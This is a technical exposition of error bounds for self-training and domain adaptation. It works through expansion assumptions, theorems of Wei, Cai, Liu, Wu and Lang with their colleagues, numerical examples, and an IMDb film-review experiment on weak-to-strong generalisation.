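Leaving out the subtraction gives a valid but loose limit. A better one uses the fact that the errors of the two classifiers differ by at most D(g), so e ≥ err_T(g) − D(g). Substituting this into the lemma and solving for the student's error gives

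err_T(g) ≤ c/(c − 1) · (D(g) + R(g)).

Suppose c = 6, the student disagrees with the teacher on 11% of inputs, and its instability is at most 2%. The label-free limit is then 1.2 × 13% = 15.6%. If we knew that e was 10%, the lemma itself would give 10.2%. The label-free version can never fall below D(g), so it barely accounts for the student's corrections. We can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the student corrected the teacher or departed from correct labels.

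The same formula applies to the teacher. Its disagreement with itself is zero, so its error is at most c/(c − 1) times its instability. With c = 6 and an instability of 9%, the bound is 10.8%. This assumes that a is at most 1/6, since c could not otherwise be 6.

A different assumption about expansion can give a much lower limit. Wei and colleagues note that if sets up to half of each class expand, students with low instability can have guarantees similar to those for unlabelled data. The teacher's role is then only to exclude students that are stably wrong on more than half of a class. Such a student would disagree with the teacher on more than a share 1/2 − a of that class. If p_min is the target share of the smallest class, it is therefore enough to check that

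D(g) ≤ (1/2 − a) · p_min.

The edge argument then gives err_T(g) ≤ max{c′/(c′ − 1), 2} · R(g), where c′ is the expansion factor for sets up to half of a class. With two equally common classes and a = 10%, the check allows up to 20% disagreement. The student above has 11%, so it passes. If c′ = 1.5, its error is at most 3 × 2% = 6%.

A few labels can test the assumption about a. If the teacher makes at most 5 mistakes on 40 random target inputs from one class, its error on that class is below 25% with 95% confidence, which allows c = 4 as far as that class is concerned. With several classes, the permitted failure probability must be divided among them. This test can take fewer labels than estimating each class error precisely, although the same labels could also test the student directly.

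### How much expansion is realistic

For their Gaussian and manifold examples, Wei and colleagues get the required expansion by tripling the radius, so that any set of up to 16% of a class grows at least sixfold. But a larger radius also raises μ. In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes in 10,000 dimensions and centres 0.06 apart, tripling the radius from 0.005 to 0.015 raises μ from 0.6% to 6.7%, which makes the separation term alone 16% at c = 6. With centres 0.1 apart, μ is only about 0.02% at the larger radius, and the limit for a teacher with 10% error is about 4.1%.

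A good teacher makes the larger radius unnecessary in this example. At the original radius, half of a class grows by a factor of 1.68, but a tenth of it grows by a factor of 3.9. With a teacher error of 10% in both classes and centres 0.06 apart, the theorem bounds the student's error at 8.6%.

The condition is harder to meet when a class is made of separate groups. Suppose a group with a share s of its class has no neighbours in the rest of the class. If s is at most a, the group is a set that does not grow, and the condition fails. If s is larger, a part of the group with share a can grow at most to the whole group, so c is at most s/a. With a = 10%, a factor of 6 requires every isolated group to make up at least 60% of its class, so a class cannot have two. In the vehicle example, cars are 10% of the target class, so the condition would fail if they were not connected to the motorcycles.

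Cai and colleagues make the same objection in general terms, saying that using the theorem directly would require a stringent lower limit on the size of each separate group. A group below that limit can make the condition fail even if the teacher labels every example in it correctly, because the condition covers all small sets, including those with no mistakes.

### A weaker condition on the teacher's mistakes

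The appendix of Wei and colleagues' paper removes this last requirement. Let M be the set of inputs that the teacher mislabels. The relaxed condition, additive expansion, has two parameters q and α. For every part V of M with probability above q, it requires

P(N⋆(V) \ M) > P(V) + α,

where N⋆(V) again contains only neighbours of the same class. In words, every sizeable group of mistakes must have correctly labelled neighbours that outweigh it by more than α. Sets that the teacher labels correctly no longer have to expand, and neither do groups of mistakes with a total probability of at most q.

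Theorem A.2 then considers any student for which

P[g(x) ≠ g_tc(x) or x is unstable] ≤ e + α,

and bounds its error by

err_T(g) ≤ 2(q + R(g)) + D(g) − e.

The proof is another counting argument. Let V be the set of stable inputs that both classifiers mislabel, and suppose P(V) > q. The student is either unstable or disagrees with the teacher on every neighbour of V outside M, and these neighbours have total probability above P(V) + α. The same holds on the inputs in M but not in V, which have probability e − P(V). The probability that the student is unstable or disagrees with the teacher would then exceed e + α, which contradicts the assumption. So P(V) is at most q, and the probability that both classifiers mislabel an input is at most q + R(g). Step 1 of the earlier proof then gives the bound.

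For example, let e = 10%, q = 1% and α = 2%. A student with 10% disagreement and 2% instability meets the requirement, and its error is at most 2 × 3% = 6%. We still can't check the requirement without labels, because that means comparing a measurable probability with e.

The experiment with generated images supports this condition better than it supports the original one. Correctly labelled neighbours of the classifier's mistakes made up at least 13.7% of the images, more than twice the share it misclassified. But this result covers only the full set of mistakes, and the condition also applies to its subsets. A cluster of mistakes larger than q could have few correctly labelled neighbours.

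### Severe shifts and worst-case stability

The relaxed condition still needs correct pseudo-labels near the wrong ones. If the source contains no Labradors and the teacher mistakes every target Labrador for another kind of animal, correct labels can spread to them only from neighbouring dogs of other breeds in the target. If the target contains no other dogs, the teacher is wrong on the whole class and there are no correct pseudo-labels to spread. Cai and colleagues consider this the theorem's main drawback for domain adaptation, since a teacher trained on the source may be a poor guide to the target when the shift is severe. The theorem uses no source inputs, so correctly labelled source dogs cannot help even if they are close to the Labradors.

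Lang and colleagues raise a separate objection to using worst-case stability. If every input has even one adversarial example in its transformation set, R(g) is 1 and the limit exceeds 100%, however accurate the student is. They cite experiments in which students correct their teachers without adversarial training, and adversarial training adds little further correction. The theorem therefore gives one sufficient explanation for such corrections but cannot account for those made by students with high worst-case instability.

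## When the teacher is reliable only on the source

Cai and colleagues prove a bound for teachers that are too unreliable on the target for the theorem of Wei and colleagues to apply. Their bound uses the teacher's labels only on the source and relies on the student's stability to extend them to the target, but it requires source and target inputs to be connected and the student's instability to be very small.

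### Components, teacher margin and shift ratio

The analysis divides the source into groups S₁, …, S_m and the target into groups T₁, …, T_m. Each union Sᵢ ∪ Tᵢ forms a component whose inputs all have the same true label yᵢ. Components do not overlap, but several may share a label.

The teacher margin γ describes how reliable the teacher is on the source. In every component, and for every wrong label k,

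P_{x∼Sᵢ}[g_tc(x) = yᵢ] ≥ P_{x∼Sᵢ}[g_tc(x) = k] + γ.

The shift ratio r limits how much more common a component may be in the target than in the source:

P_T[Tᵢ] ≤ r · P_S[Sᵢ].

In the vehicle example, suppose that vehicles make up half of each domain and that the teacher labels every person correctly. Let cars, motorcycles and persons each form a component. The teacher labels 30% of motorcycles as persons, so its margin on motorcycles is 70% − 30% = 40 percentage points. This is the smallest margin of the three components, so γ = 0.4. Motorcycles make up 50% of vehicles in the source and 90% in the target, so r = 90/50 = 1.8.

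Expansion must hold within each component of the even mix of source and target, counting only neighbours from the same component. This assumption is weaker than expansion across a whole class, because cars need not be connected to motorcycles. But source motorcycles must still be connected to target motorcycles.

Training does not use the components, so whoever derives the bound can choose the division that makes it smallest. If cars and motorcycles are connected, they can form a single component. The teacher mislabels 16% of the source vehicles, so merging the two groups raises γ to 0.84 − 0.16 = 0.68. It also lowers r to 1, because the overall share of vehicles has not changed. However, c then has to hold for the whole class, so it may be smaller. A target group with no source counterpart has to join another group's component, since no finite r covers it on its own. The Labradors, for example,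 can only be in a component that also contains source dogs.

### The training rule and the bound

Let D_S(g) = P_{x∼S}[g(x) ≠ g_tc(x)] be the student's disagreement with the teacher on the source, and let R(g) be its instability on the even mix of source and target. The student minimises D_S(g) subject to

R(g) ≤ μ,

where μ is large enough that the true labelling satisfies R(g⋆) < μ. If every component satisfies (1/2, c)-expansion and the student's model class contains g⋆, Cai and colleagues show that

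err_T(g) ≤ max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 8rμ/γ.

The bound does not include the teacher's target error, so it holds even if the teacher is wrong on the entire target. Training compares the student with the teacher only on the source, so wrong pseudo-labels on the target don't affect the student. The limit on instability carries the source labels over to the target. If the student labels the source poodles "dog" and the target Labradors "cat", its prediction must change somewhere inside a connected component, and expansion makes many inputs unstable there.

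Any c above 1 is enough, whereas the theorem for mostly correct teachers needs c above 3. The teacher can also be inaccurate on the source, as long as the correct label is its most frequent prediction in every component. With two classes, a teacher that is right on 60% of each source component has a margin of 0.2. As separation improves and μ approaches zero, the bound also approaches zero, so the student can become far more accurate than its teacher on both domains.

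The result does not depend on the target pseudo-labels, so it would be the same if the teacher labelled no target inputs. Lang and colleagues adapt this kind of argument to teachers that label only some inputs, and show that their bounds generalise several earlier results on distribution shift.

### The proof in three steps

A component's majority label is the label that the student predicts for the largest share of the component's stable inputs. The minority set consists of all inputs, stable or not, whose predicted label differs from the majority label of their component. Let C be an upper bound on the probability of this set under the even mix.

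1. **The minority set is small.** The stable inputs in the minority set can be sorted by predicted label into two parts, each covering at most half of every component. The edge of either part contains only unstable inputs, as in the edge argument for whole classes, so each part has a probability of at most max{1/(c − 1), 1} · μ. The unstable inputs in the minority set add at most μ. In total, C = max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · μ.

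2. **Few components disagree much with the teacher.** Call a component inconsistent if the student's disagreement with the teacher on its source part exceeds the teacher's error there by more than γ/2. The true labelling is one of the permitted classifiers, and its disagreement with the teacher is exactly the teacher's source error. The student fits the teacher at least as well overall, so it must make up for the inconsistent components elsewhere. It can do so only by copying the teacher's mistakes, and inputs on which it departs from the majority label limit how much it can save this way. The savings are therefore at most the source probability of the minority set, which is at most 2C because the source is half of the mix. Dividing by γ/2 limits the source share of the inconsistent components to 4C/γ.

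3. **The remaining errors add up.** In the worst case, the student is wrong on the whole target part of every inconsistent component. This contributes at most 4rC/γ. In a consistent component with the correct majority label, only minority inputs are errors. If the majority label is wrong, the teacher's margin forces at least a share γ/2 of the source part into the minority set, since otherwise the student would disagree with the teacher too often. Such components are therefore rare as well. Together, the consistent components contribute at most another 4rC/γ, which brings the total to 8rC/γ.

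Inserting the value of C from step 1 gives the theorem.

### How small the instability has to be

With c = 2, r = 2, γ = 0.5 and μ = 0.1%, the limit on the target error is

3 × 8 × 2 × 0.001 / 0.5 = 9.6%.

With μ = 1%, it is 96%. An error rate cannot exceed 100%, so the bound says nothing once

μ ≥ γ / (8r · max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3}).

For c of at least 2, this threshold is γ/(24r), or about 1.04% in the example. Even with a perfect teacher and unchanged component shares (γ = r = 1), it rises only to 4.2%. The table varies c while keeping r = 2 and γ = 0.5.

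| c | Multiplier | μ needed for a limit of 10% | μ at which the limit reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 21 | 0.015% | 0.15% |
| 1.2 | 11 | 0.028% | 0.28% |
| 1.5 | 5 | 0.063% | 0.63% |
| 2 or more | 3 | 0.10% | 1.04% |

Values this small are hard to confirm. With 10,000 inputs, the allowance from Hoeffding's inequality is 1.2 percentage points, which is larger than every value in the table. An exact calculation gives a tighter bound when no failures occur. If about 3,000 random inputs from the mix all receive a stability certificate, R(g) is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. The classifier in the earlier example is far too unstable to meet any value in the table, because a search found label changes on 3% of inputs.

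#### The version for constant expansion

Constant expansion, which ignores isolated groups with a total probability below q, leads to a similar result. With its other parameter set to μ, step 1 gives C = 2 max(q, μ) + μ, and the other two steps stay the same:

err_T(g) ≤ (8r/γ) · (2 max(q, μ) + μ).

Theorem 2.2 of Cai and colleagues has an additional factor of μ on the right-hand side. Neither their lemmas nor their finite-sample theorem supports this factor, and a simple case rules it out. If the teacher is perfect on the source, with γ = r = 1, q no larger than μ, and μ = 0.1%, the student can match the teacher everywhere on the source and still mislabel almost 0.2% of the target inputs by using all of its permitted instability there. The formula with the extra factor would limit the error to 0.0024%, while the formula above gives 2.4%.

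### A tighter count

The threshold γ/2 in the proof makes the published bound four times larger than necessary. Adding up the disagreement directly, without the threshold, removes this factor of four. For component i, let eᵢ be the teacher's error on the source part and mᵢ the share of the source part that lies in the minority set.

If the student's majority label is correct, the student disagrees with the teacher on at least a share eᵢ − mᵢ of the source part. If the majority label is wrong, the teacher gives that label at least γ less often than the correct one, so the disagreement is at least eᵢ + γ − mᵢ. Let W be the total source share of the components with a wrong majority label, and let M be the minority set. Averaging over all components gives

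D_S(g) ≥ err_S(g_tc) + γW − P_S[M].

On the target, the components with a wrong majority label contribute at most rW to the error, and the others contribute at most P_T[M]. The sum P_S[M] + P_T[M] is at most 2C, and r/γ is at least 1, because r cannot be below 1 when the shares in each domain add up to 100%. Therefore

err_T(g) ≤ (r/γ) · (2C + D_S(g) − err_S(g_tc)).

For the trained student, D_S(g) is at most err_S(g_tc), and the limit becomes 2rC/γ. In the numerical example, the limits of 9.6% and 96% fall to 2.4% and 24%. The threshold above which the bound is uninformative rises from 1.04% to 4.2%.

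With only two classes, the stable minority inputs never cover more than half of a component, so step 1 does not have to split them. The multiplier falls to max{c/(c − 1), 2}, which reduces 2.4% to 1.6%. With γ = r = 1, this version gives the same target limit as the theorem for unlabelled data does after source labels have confirmed the class names.

The direct count also applies to a student that did not reach the minimum in training, because it contains the student's actual disagreement. We can measure D_S(g) and err_S(g_tc) on held-out labelled source data, and use the upper estimate of R(g) in place of μ when computing C. The source labels themselves can even serve as the teacher. They have γ = 1 and no errors, and D_S(g) is then the student's own source error, so

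err_T(g) ≤ r · (err_S(g) + 2C).

Suppose the student has a source error of 2% and an instability of at most 0.5%, with c = 2 and r = 2. Then C = 1.5%, and the target error is at most 2 × (2% + 3%) = 10%. We still have to assume r, c and the existence of suitable components.

### A third dataset that links source and target

Source and target may have too few neighbours in common even when other data lie between them. Cai and colleagues extend the theorem to a third, unlabelled distribution U that covers both domains. Expansion then has to hold on U, and R(g) is the student's instability on U. The teacher still supplies labels only on the source. A constant κ ≥ 1 describes how well U covers the two domains:

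P_S(A) ≤ κ · P_U(A) and P_T(A) ≤ κ · P_U(A) for every set A.

With multiplicative expansion, the bound becomes

err_T(g) ≤ max{(c + 1)/(c − 1), 3} · 4κrμ/γ.

For the even mix of source and target, κ = 2, and the original theorem returns.

In the earlier interval example, where neighbours are at most 0.1 apart, a gap of 0.12 between source and target gives c = 1. If U is uniform from 0 to 1.12, it covers the gap. The sets that expand least are then the left and right halves, which grow from length 0.56 to 0.66, so c is about 1.18. Each domain has length 0.5, so κ = 1.12/0.5 = 2.24.

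The paper states the condition on κ separately for the conditional distributions within each component, but the proof needs it for the whole distributions, as written above. The difference matters when a component is rare in U. Suppose a component makes up half of the source and half of the target but only 0.05% of U, and μ = 0.1%. Even if the student is unstable on every input from this component in U, it stays within the limit. It can then be right on the component's source part and wrong on its target part, which gives a target error of 50%. Under the condition for whole distributions, κ is at least 1,000 here, which prevents a misleadingly small bound. A large linking dataset is therefore useful only if it contains enough inputs from every component.

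Several familiar problems are special cases:

- **One domain.** If S, T and U are the same, κ = r = 1, and the theorem describes a student that corrects a noisy teacher within a single domain. Unlike the theorem of Wei and colleagues, it allows the teacher to mislabel a third or more of a class.
- **Domain expansion.** If U is the target and the source is a part of it, the student has to extend labels from that part to the rest. When the labelled part has a probability of 10% under U, κ is 10.
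- **Domain extrapolation.** Source and target are connected only through other data in U, as in the interval example.
- **Several source domains.** U combines all of them, and some may be unlabelled. The target needs no data of its own in training if U covers it, which makes this a form of domain generalisation.

Coverage is a strict requirement, because κ is infinite if a target contains inputs that occur in none of the source domains. Cai and colleagues therefore suggest looking for coverage in a learned feature space as well as among the raw inputs.

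### Testing a target-trained classifier on the source

A classifier trained on target pseudo-labels can also be tested on the source, where true labels exist. Liu, Wang and Long (2021), in *Cycle Self-Training for Domain Adaptation*, build this test into the training. Their method repeats three steps:

1. A source classifier predicts labels for the target inputs.
2. A second classifier, which uses the same learned features, trains on these pseudo-labels alone.
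3. The training program adjusts the shared features so that both classifiers do well on the labelled source data.

The idea is that correct pseudo-labels should produce a classifier that also works on the source, while wrong ones often will not.

Let g_S be the source classifier and g_T the target-trained one. The theorem assumes equal class shares in both domains and constant expansion with parameters q and ξ in each class of the even mix. It states that

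err_T(g_S) ≤ err_S(g_T) + P_{x∼T}[g_S(x) ≠ g_T(x)] + 2q + R(g_T)/min{ξ, q}.

Labelled source data give the first term, and unlabelled target inputs give the second. A prediction counts as unstable here if it changes anywhere in the full neighbourhood, not only in the smaller transformation set.

The last two terms come from comparing g_T's errors on the two domains. If g_T's instability within a class is below min{ξ, q}, expansion implies that g_T mislabels either at most a share q of the class or at least a share 1 − q. Its source and target errors on the class therefore differ by at most 2q. By Markov's inequality, the classes at or above this threshold have a total share of at most R(g_T)/min{ξ, q}, and the proof treats g_T as wrong on their whole target part. Adding the disagreement between g_T and g_S turns the bound for g_T into one for g_S.

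This bound falls slowly as stability improves. If c = 2, constant expansion holds for any choice of q = ξ, and the best choice makes the last two terms add up to 2√(2R(g_T)). An instability of 0.1% makes that sum 8.9%, so with a source error of 3% and a disagreement of 2%, the limit for g_S is 13.9%. The direct count gives 3% + 0.6% = 3.6% for g_T, and adding the same 2% disagreement gives a limit of 5.6% for g_S.

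#### A case where standard self-training fails

Liu and colleagues construct a problem in which several rules fit the source perfectly but only one works on the target. Each input has d coordinates with values −1, 0 or 1, and its true label is

y = x₁² − x₂².

The coordinates x₁ and x₂ are independent, and each is nonzero with probability 10% in the source and 50% in the target. Every other coordinate copies x₂ in the source and x₁ in the target, up to a random sign. Squaring removes the sign, so x₁² − x₃² equals the true label on every source input. On the target, this expression is always 0, while the true label is nonzero half the time.

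All d − 1 such rules fit the source equally well, and standard self-training picks one at random. With d = 11, it picks a wrong rule with probability 90%, and its target error is then 50%. Making the two domains' features look alike does not help either, because the correct rule's features differ more between the domains than the wrong rules' features do.

Testing the second classifier on the source reveals the mistake. A wrong rule gives every target input the pseudo-label 0, so a classifier trained on those labels learns to predict 0 everywhere, which is wrong on 18% of the source. The correct rule produces pseudo-labels from which the second classifier can learn to label the source without error. The paper proves that, given enough target inputs, cycle self-training finds the correct rule with high probability.

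But wrong pseudo-labels can also pass the test. As in the earlier example of two indistinguishable worlds, changing every true target label would leave the source score perfect, so a good score cannot replace the theorem's expansion assumption.

#### Results

In the published experiments, cycle self-training had the best accuracy on 21 of 25 adaptation tasks. The experiments compared it with FixMatch, a self-training method that trains a network to make the same prediction on weakly and strongly altered copies of an image. Both methods used a ResNet-50.

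| Dataset | FixMatch | Cycle self-training |
|---|---|---|
| Office-Home: 12 shifts between art, clip art, product images and photographs | 67.7% | 73.0% |
| VisDA-2017: synthetic images to real ones | 74.5% | 79.9% |

On VisDA-2017, Liu and colleagues also compared each class's share of the pseudo-labels with its true share of the target data. The pseudo-labels' error rate is at least half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. This lower bound stayed at about 0.26 throughout standard self-training, so the pseudo-labels' accuracy could not exceed about 74%. Cycle self-training reduced the bound to 0.12.

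The cycle alone does not account for the gain. The full method also minimises Tsallis entropy, a measure of uncertainty that penalises undecided predictions less than the usual entropy does. Without this term, the method's accuracy on VisDA-2017 was 72.0%, below that of FixMatch. Adding the term to FixMatch raised its accuracy to 76.3%. The experiments did not measure q, ξ or worst-case instability, so they support the training method more than the error bound.

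### Label propagation without source data

Sometimes the source data are private and only the trained source classifier is available. *Chaos to Order* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) adapts the propagation argument to this case. The method divides the target inputs by the classifier's confidence, using a threshold that varies with the class and the progress of training. For confident inputs, called inner samples, it trains the classifier to make predictions that agree with those for their nearest neighbours in feature space, giving more weight to more similar neighbours. The remaining inputs, called outliers, often have no reliable neighbours, so the method trains the classifier to give the same answer on weakly and strongly altered copies of each one.

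Their theorem assumes constant expansion and a constant κ that limits how much more probable any set can be among the inner samples or the outliers than in a common reference distribution. The bound is

err_T(g) ≤ 4κ · max(q, μ) + (1 + κ)μ.

With κ = 2 and q no larger than μ = 0.1%, the formula gives 1.1%. It no longer depends on the teacher margin or the shift ratio, but nothing in it ties the student to correct labels either. The proof counts only minority inputs and unstable inputs as errors, so it assumes that the majority label of each group is correct. The formula would even cover a classifier that always predicts "person", so it needs the additional assumption that the adapted classifier's majority label is correct in every group.

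With that assumption, a simpler bound is available. If expansion holds on the target as a whole, every error lies in the minority set, and step 1 of the earlier proof gives

err_T(g) ≤ 2 max(q, μ) + μ,

or 0.3% in the example. It needs neither κ nor the division into inner samples and outliers.

The assumption about majority labels can fail on difficult shifts. When Wu and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbour of each target image on Office-Home, its predicted label was correct for 70.0% of images in the shift from products to photographs, but for only 33.6% in the shift from products to clip art. After adaptation, the method's accuracy averaged 76.1% on Office-Home and 88.7% on VisDA, where it used the larger ResNet-101 network, but it was 58.4% in the shift from products to clip art and 53.3% on the trucks in VisDA. At such error rates, the classifier may well give some groups the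 wrong majority label. A few true labels from each suspected group can reveal this, but someone must first identify the groups.

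## When the teacher leaves some inputs unlabelled

Many teachers label only part of the data. A rule that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "incredible" doesn't label reviews without that word, and a program that keeps only confident pseudo-labels leaves the other inputs unlabelled. The student still has to label every input. Lang and colleagues treat this as a shift between two domains, with the pseudo-labelled inputs as the source and the rest as the target, and bound the student's error on both. Their work is part of research on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a capable student outperforms the weaker teacher that supplied its labels.

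The two domains have no inputs in common, so importance weighting cannot help. The theorem for mostly correct teachers applies only if we count every missing pseudo-label as a mistake. It requires the teacher to mislabel less than a third of each class, so the teacher would have to label more than two thirds of every class. In the film-review experiment of Lang and colleagues, the teacher labels only 6% of the reviews, so the theorem does not apply.

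### Covered and uncovered inputs

The bounds apply to one class at a time, or to any other group of inputs with a single true label. Within that class:

- S contains the covered inputs, which have a pseudo-label, and T contains the uncovered ones.
- S⁺ is the part of S with correct pseudo-labels, and S⁻ is the part with wrong ones.
- α is the teacher's error on S, which must be below one half.
- D is the share of S on which the student disagrees with the teacher.
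- R_S and R_T are the shares of S and T on which the student is unstable.

Here, an input x is stable only if the student's prediction stays the same throughout the wide neighbourhood N(x), not just the smaller set B(x). All neighbours of a stable input therefore get the same prediction as that input, even if they are not stable themselves.

Expansion between two sets works as before. From B into A, with parameters c and q, it requires

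P(N(U) | A) > c · P(U | B)

for every set U inside B with P(U | B) > q that could be the stable mistakes, or the stable correct predictions, of a classifier in the student's model class. The factor c is at most 1 in these bounds, because a set that fills B can at most reach all of A. No separate condition limits neighbours with different true labels. They matter only through instability, since a student that labels both neighbours correctly is unstable at both.

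### Correcting wrong pseudo-labels

Theorem 4.1 concerns the covered inputs. It assumes expansion from S⁺ into S⁻ for the sets that the student can label both stably and correctly, with q < ¾(1 − 2α). It also requires that

P[g disagrees with the teacher or is unstable | S] ≤ (1 − α + 3cα)/4.

The student's error on S is then at most

D + α(1 − 3c/2) + 2α/(1 − 2α) · R_S.

Even without an expansion assumption, the triangle inequality bounds the student's error by D + α. The theorem subtracts 3cα/2 from this bound and adds a penalty for instability. The resulting bound can fall below α, in which case the student must have corrected some of its teacher's mistakes.

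The proof follows correct predictions from S⁺ into S⁻.

1. Let s be the share of S⁺ that the student labels stably and correctly. The conditions ensure that s exceeds q, so the neighbours of these inputs make up more than a share cs of S⁻. The student labels all these neighbours correctly, so it repeats at most a share 1 − cs of the teacher's mistakes.
2. Let m be the share of S that both classifiers mislabel. The student disagrees with the teacher wherever only one of them is wrong, so D ≥ (err_S(g) − m) + (α − m). Since m is at most α(1 − cs), the student's error is at most D + α(1 − 2cs).
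3. The inputs on which the student disagrees or is unstable include the rest of S⁺ and the corrected part of S⁻. Their share of S is therefore at least (1 − α)(1 − s) + cαs. The condition on this share forces s to be at least ¾, which gives the limit D + α(1 − 3c/2).

Counted this way, the theorem does not need its instability term, because the condition already limits instability. A tighter version in the appendix does need it. It replaces the value ¾ by solving step 3 for s, and it can be written as

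err_S(g) ≤ D + α − 2cα · (1 − α − D − R_S)/(1 − α − cα).

It requires only that the student disagrees or is unstable on at most a fraction 1 − q − α of S. With α = 20%, D = 15%, c = 0.8 and R_S = 2%, Theorem 4.1 gives an error bound of 12.3%, and the tighter version gives 3.5%.

Step 3 also tests an assumed value of c. If that value is correct, the share in that step is at least cα, however well the student fits the pseudo-labels. So if D + R_S is smaller than cα on a large held-out sample, the assumed c is too high. The student has then copied more of its teacher's mistakes than the expansion assumption allows.

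### The error on uncovered inputs

Theorem 4.2 bounds the student's error on T, where it has seen no pseudo-labels. It makes three assumptions:

- The sets of uncovered inputs that the student can stably mislabel expand into S⁺.
- The sets of uncovered inputs that it can stably label correctly expand into S⁻.
- The student satisfies D + R_T < c(1 − q − α).

Its error on T is then at most

(1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · R_T + max{q, (D − cα)/(c(1 − 2α))}.

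The assumption about S⁻ may look odd, since wrong pseudo-labels are hardly desirable neighbours. Its purpose is to account for the disagreement D. Suppose the student is stably wrong on a share m of T. Its wrong predictions carry over to more than a share cm of S⁺, where they contradict correct pseudo-labels. It is stably right on a share 1 − R_T − m, and these predictions carry over to S⁻, where they contradict wrong pseudo-labels. Together,

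D ≥ (1 − α)cm + αc(1 − R_T − m).

Solving for m and adding R_T for the unstable inputs gives the bound. Sets smaller than q need not expand, so q appears in the maximum. The assumption on D + R_T rules out a student that is both correct and stable on almost none of T.

With c = 1, q = 0 and a perfectly stable student, the bound is (D − α)/(1 − 2α), which is Blum and Mitchell's result for two independent views. A teacher error of 20% and a disagreement of 23% give a bound of 5%, as in the earlier co-training example. At c = 0.8 the bound rises to 14.6%, and an instability of 2% raises it further to 17.2%.

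Lang and colleagues also prove a version that needs expansion into S⁺ only:

err_T(g) ≤ R_T + max{q, D/(c(1 − α))}.

This version treats all disagreement as a possible sign of mistakes, even when it comes from correcting the teacher. With c = 0.8 and no instability, its limit in the same example is 36%.

If the true source labels serve as the teacher, S⁻ is empty and D is the student's own source error. The last formula becomes

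err_T(g) ≤ R_T + max{q, err_S(g)/c}.

A class with a source error of 2%, c = 0.5, q below 4% and a target instability of 1% has a target error of at most 5%. Anyone with labelled source data can measure err_S(g) for each class. Instability is harder to measure for each target class because the target examples have no labels, but the overall target instability is enough to bound the average error. Averaged over all classes, the target error is at most the overall target instability plus the largest value of the second term for any class.

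The theorem is convenient when most target inputs have source inputs as direct neighbours, but it cannot use longer chains of neighbours. In the interval example, the source occupied the left half, the target occupied the right half, and neighbours were at most 0.1 apart. Target inputs beyond 0.6, which make up 80% of the target, have no source neighbours. If the student could be stably wrong on exactly those inputs, expansion holds only for q of at least 0.8, and the bound is useless. The result of Cai and colleagues covers this case because it uses expansion within the whole component, which lets labels spread from one part of the target to the next.

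### Students with adversarial examples

The earlier objection to worst-case stability applies here too. If a student has an adversarial example near almost every input, R_T is near 1, and the condition D + R_T < c(1 − q − α) cannot hold because c is at most 1. A theory of how such students improve on their teachers has to allow for a few neighbours of each input being classified differently from it.

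Lang and colleagues call an input η-robust if the student gives a different label to at most a share η of its neighbours. Setting η to 0 restores worst-case stability. With a larger η, an isolated link between two inputs no longer guarantees that they receive the same label, so the data must satisfy a stronger condition.

Suppose all inputs are equally probable, and a set U of 1,000 uncovered inputs has all its neighbours in S⁺. Each member of U has 100 neighbours, 99 shared by all of U and one shared with no other member. N(U) then contains 1,099 inputs, 1,000 of which have only one neighbour in U. A student can mislabel all of U and still label those 1,000 correctly, because its prediction then changes on only 1% of each member's neighbours. Its mistakes on U therefore force only 99 mistakes on S⁺.

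Robust expansion leaves such stray links out of the count. It represents the data as a graph in which each input is a node and each pair of neighbours x and x′ is joined by an edge of weight P(x)P(x′). The robust neighbourhood size of a set U in A is the smallest value of P(V | A) over all sets V whose edges to U carry at least a share 1 − η of the total weight of U's edges. Robust expansion requires this size, instead of P(N(U) | A), to exceed c · P(U | B). In the example with η = 1%, the 99 shared neighbours carry 99% of the weight, so the 1,000 stray neighbours don't increase the robust neighbourhood size.

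The earlier proofs then need only one change. An edge is good if the student gives both ends the same label. If every member of U is η-robust, good edges carry at least a share 1 − η of U's edge weight. The inputs that good edges connect to U then form one of the sets V in the definition, so their share of A exceeds c · P(U | B). The student gives each of these inputs the same label as at least one of its neighbours in U. Both theorems still hold when R_S or R_T is replaced by the share of inputs that are not η-robust. By the Markov conversion, this share is at most v/η, where v is the average disagreement between an input and a random neighbour.

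For robust expansion into S⁻ to hold, η must be smaller than the share of the uncovered inputs' edge weight that goes to S⁻. If that share is 1%, removing 1% of the weight can delete all those links, so the expansion fails at η = 1%. It may hold at η = 0.5%, but v must then be at most 0.05% to keep v/η within 10%. So when a teacher labels few inputs, or makes few mistakes, the average disagreement must be very small for the bound to use both kinds of expansion.

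### The film-review experiment

Lang and colleagues tested the theory on IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative, with 25,000 for training and 25,000 for testing. The word-counting teacher labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if "horrible" occurs more often, and otherwise gives no label. The negative reviews it covers make up about 4% of the data, and the positive ones about 2%. It mislabels 11% of the covered negative reviews and 33% of the covered positive ones.

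The choice of student greatly affected accuracy. A linear classifier that used the words themselves as features reproduced the rule on the covered reviews and classified every uncovered review as negative, so its overall accuracy was 50.1%. A linear classifier on features from SentenceBERT, a pretrained language model, averaged 81.8% when trained on the same pseudo-labels and reached 89.4% when trained on true labels.

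The neighbours of a review were its paraphrases. For example, a negative review that called watching a film "an incredible burden" got a positive pseudo-label. Removing "incredible" produced an uncovered neighbour. GPT-4 then rewrote a sentence of that neighbour to include "horrible", and the resulting review was covered and had the correct pseudo-label. The researchers took the smallest expansion estimates and the largest disagreements from the five training runs of the heuristic search described earlier. The largest disagreements were 12% for negative reviews and 29% for positive reviews.

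| Reviews | Estimated expansion | Bound on error | Highest error in five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 0.85 into S⁻ | 5% | 4% |
| Covered, positive | 0.50 into S⁻ | 37% | 35% |
| Uncovered, negative | 0.16 into S⁺, 0.98 into S⁻ | 37% | 16% |
| Uncovered, positive | 0.75 into S⁺, 0.55 into S⁻ | 33% | 29% |

On covered negative reviews, the bound is below the teacher's error of 11%, and the student's error was indeed lower than the teacher's. On covered positive reviews, the bound is above the teacher's error of 33%. The student's error there also exceeded 33% in its worst run, but averaged 31%. Both bounds for uncovered reviews are below the 50% error of random guessing. An earlier bound by Fu and colleagues for learning from such rules counts every uncovered input as an error and would exceed 94% here.

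The uncovered bounds need expansion into both parts of S. The version that uses only S⁺ would give 84% for negative and 58% for positive reviews.

Lang and colleagues ignored the instability terms when they calculated these bounds, so each figure is a limit for a perfectly stable student. The tighter formula for covered inputs gives exactly 5% and 37% when R_S = 0. Each percentage point of instability would add 0.23 points to the limit for covered negative reviews and 0.65 points to the limit for covered positive ones. The limit for negative reviews would stay below the teacher's error until instability reached about 25%.

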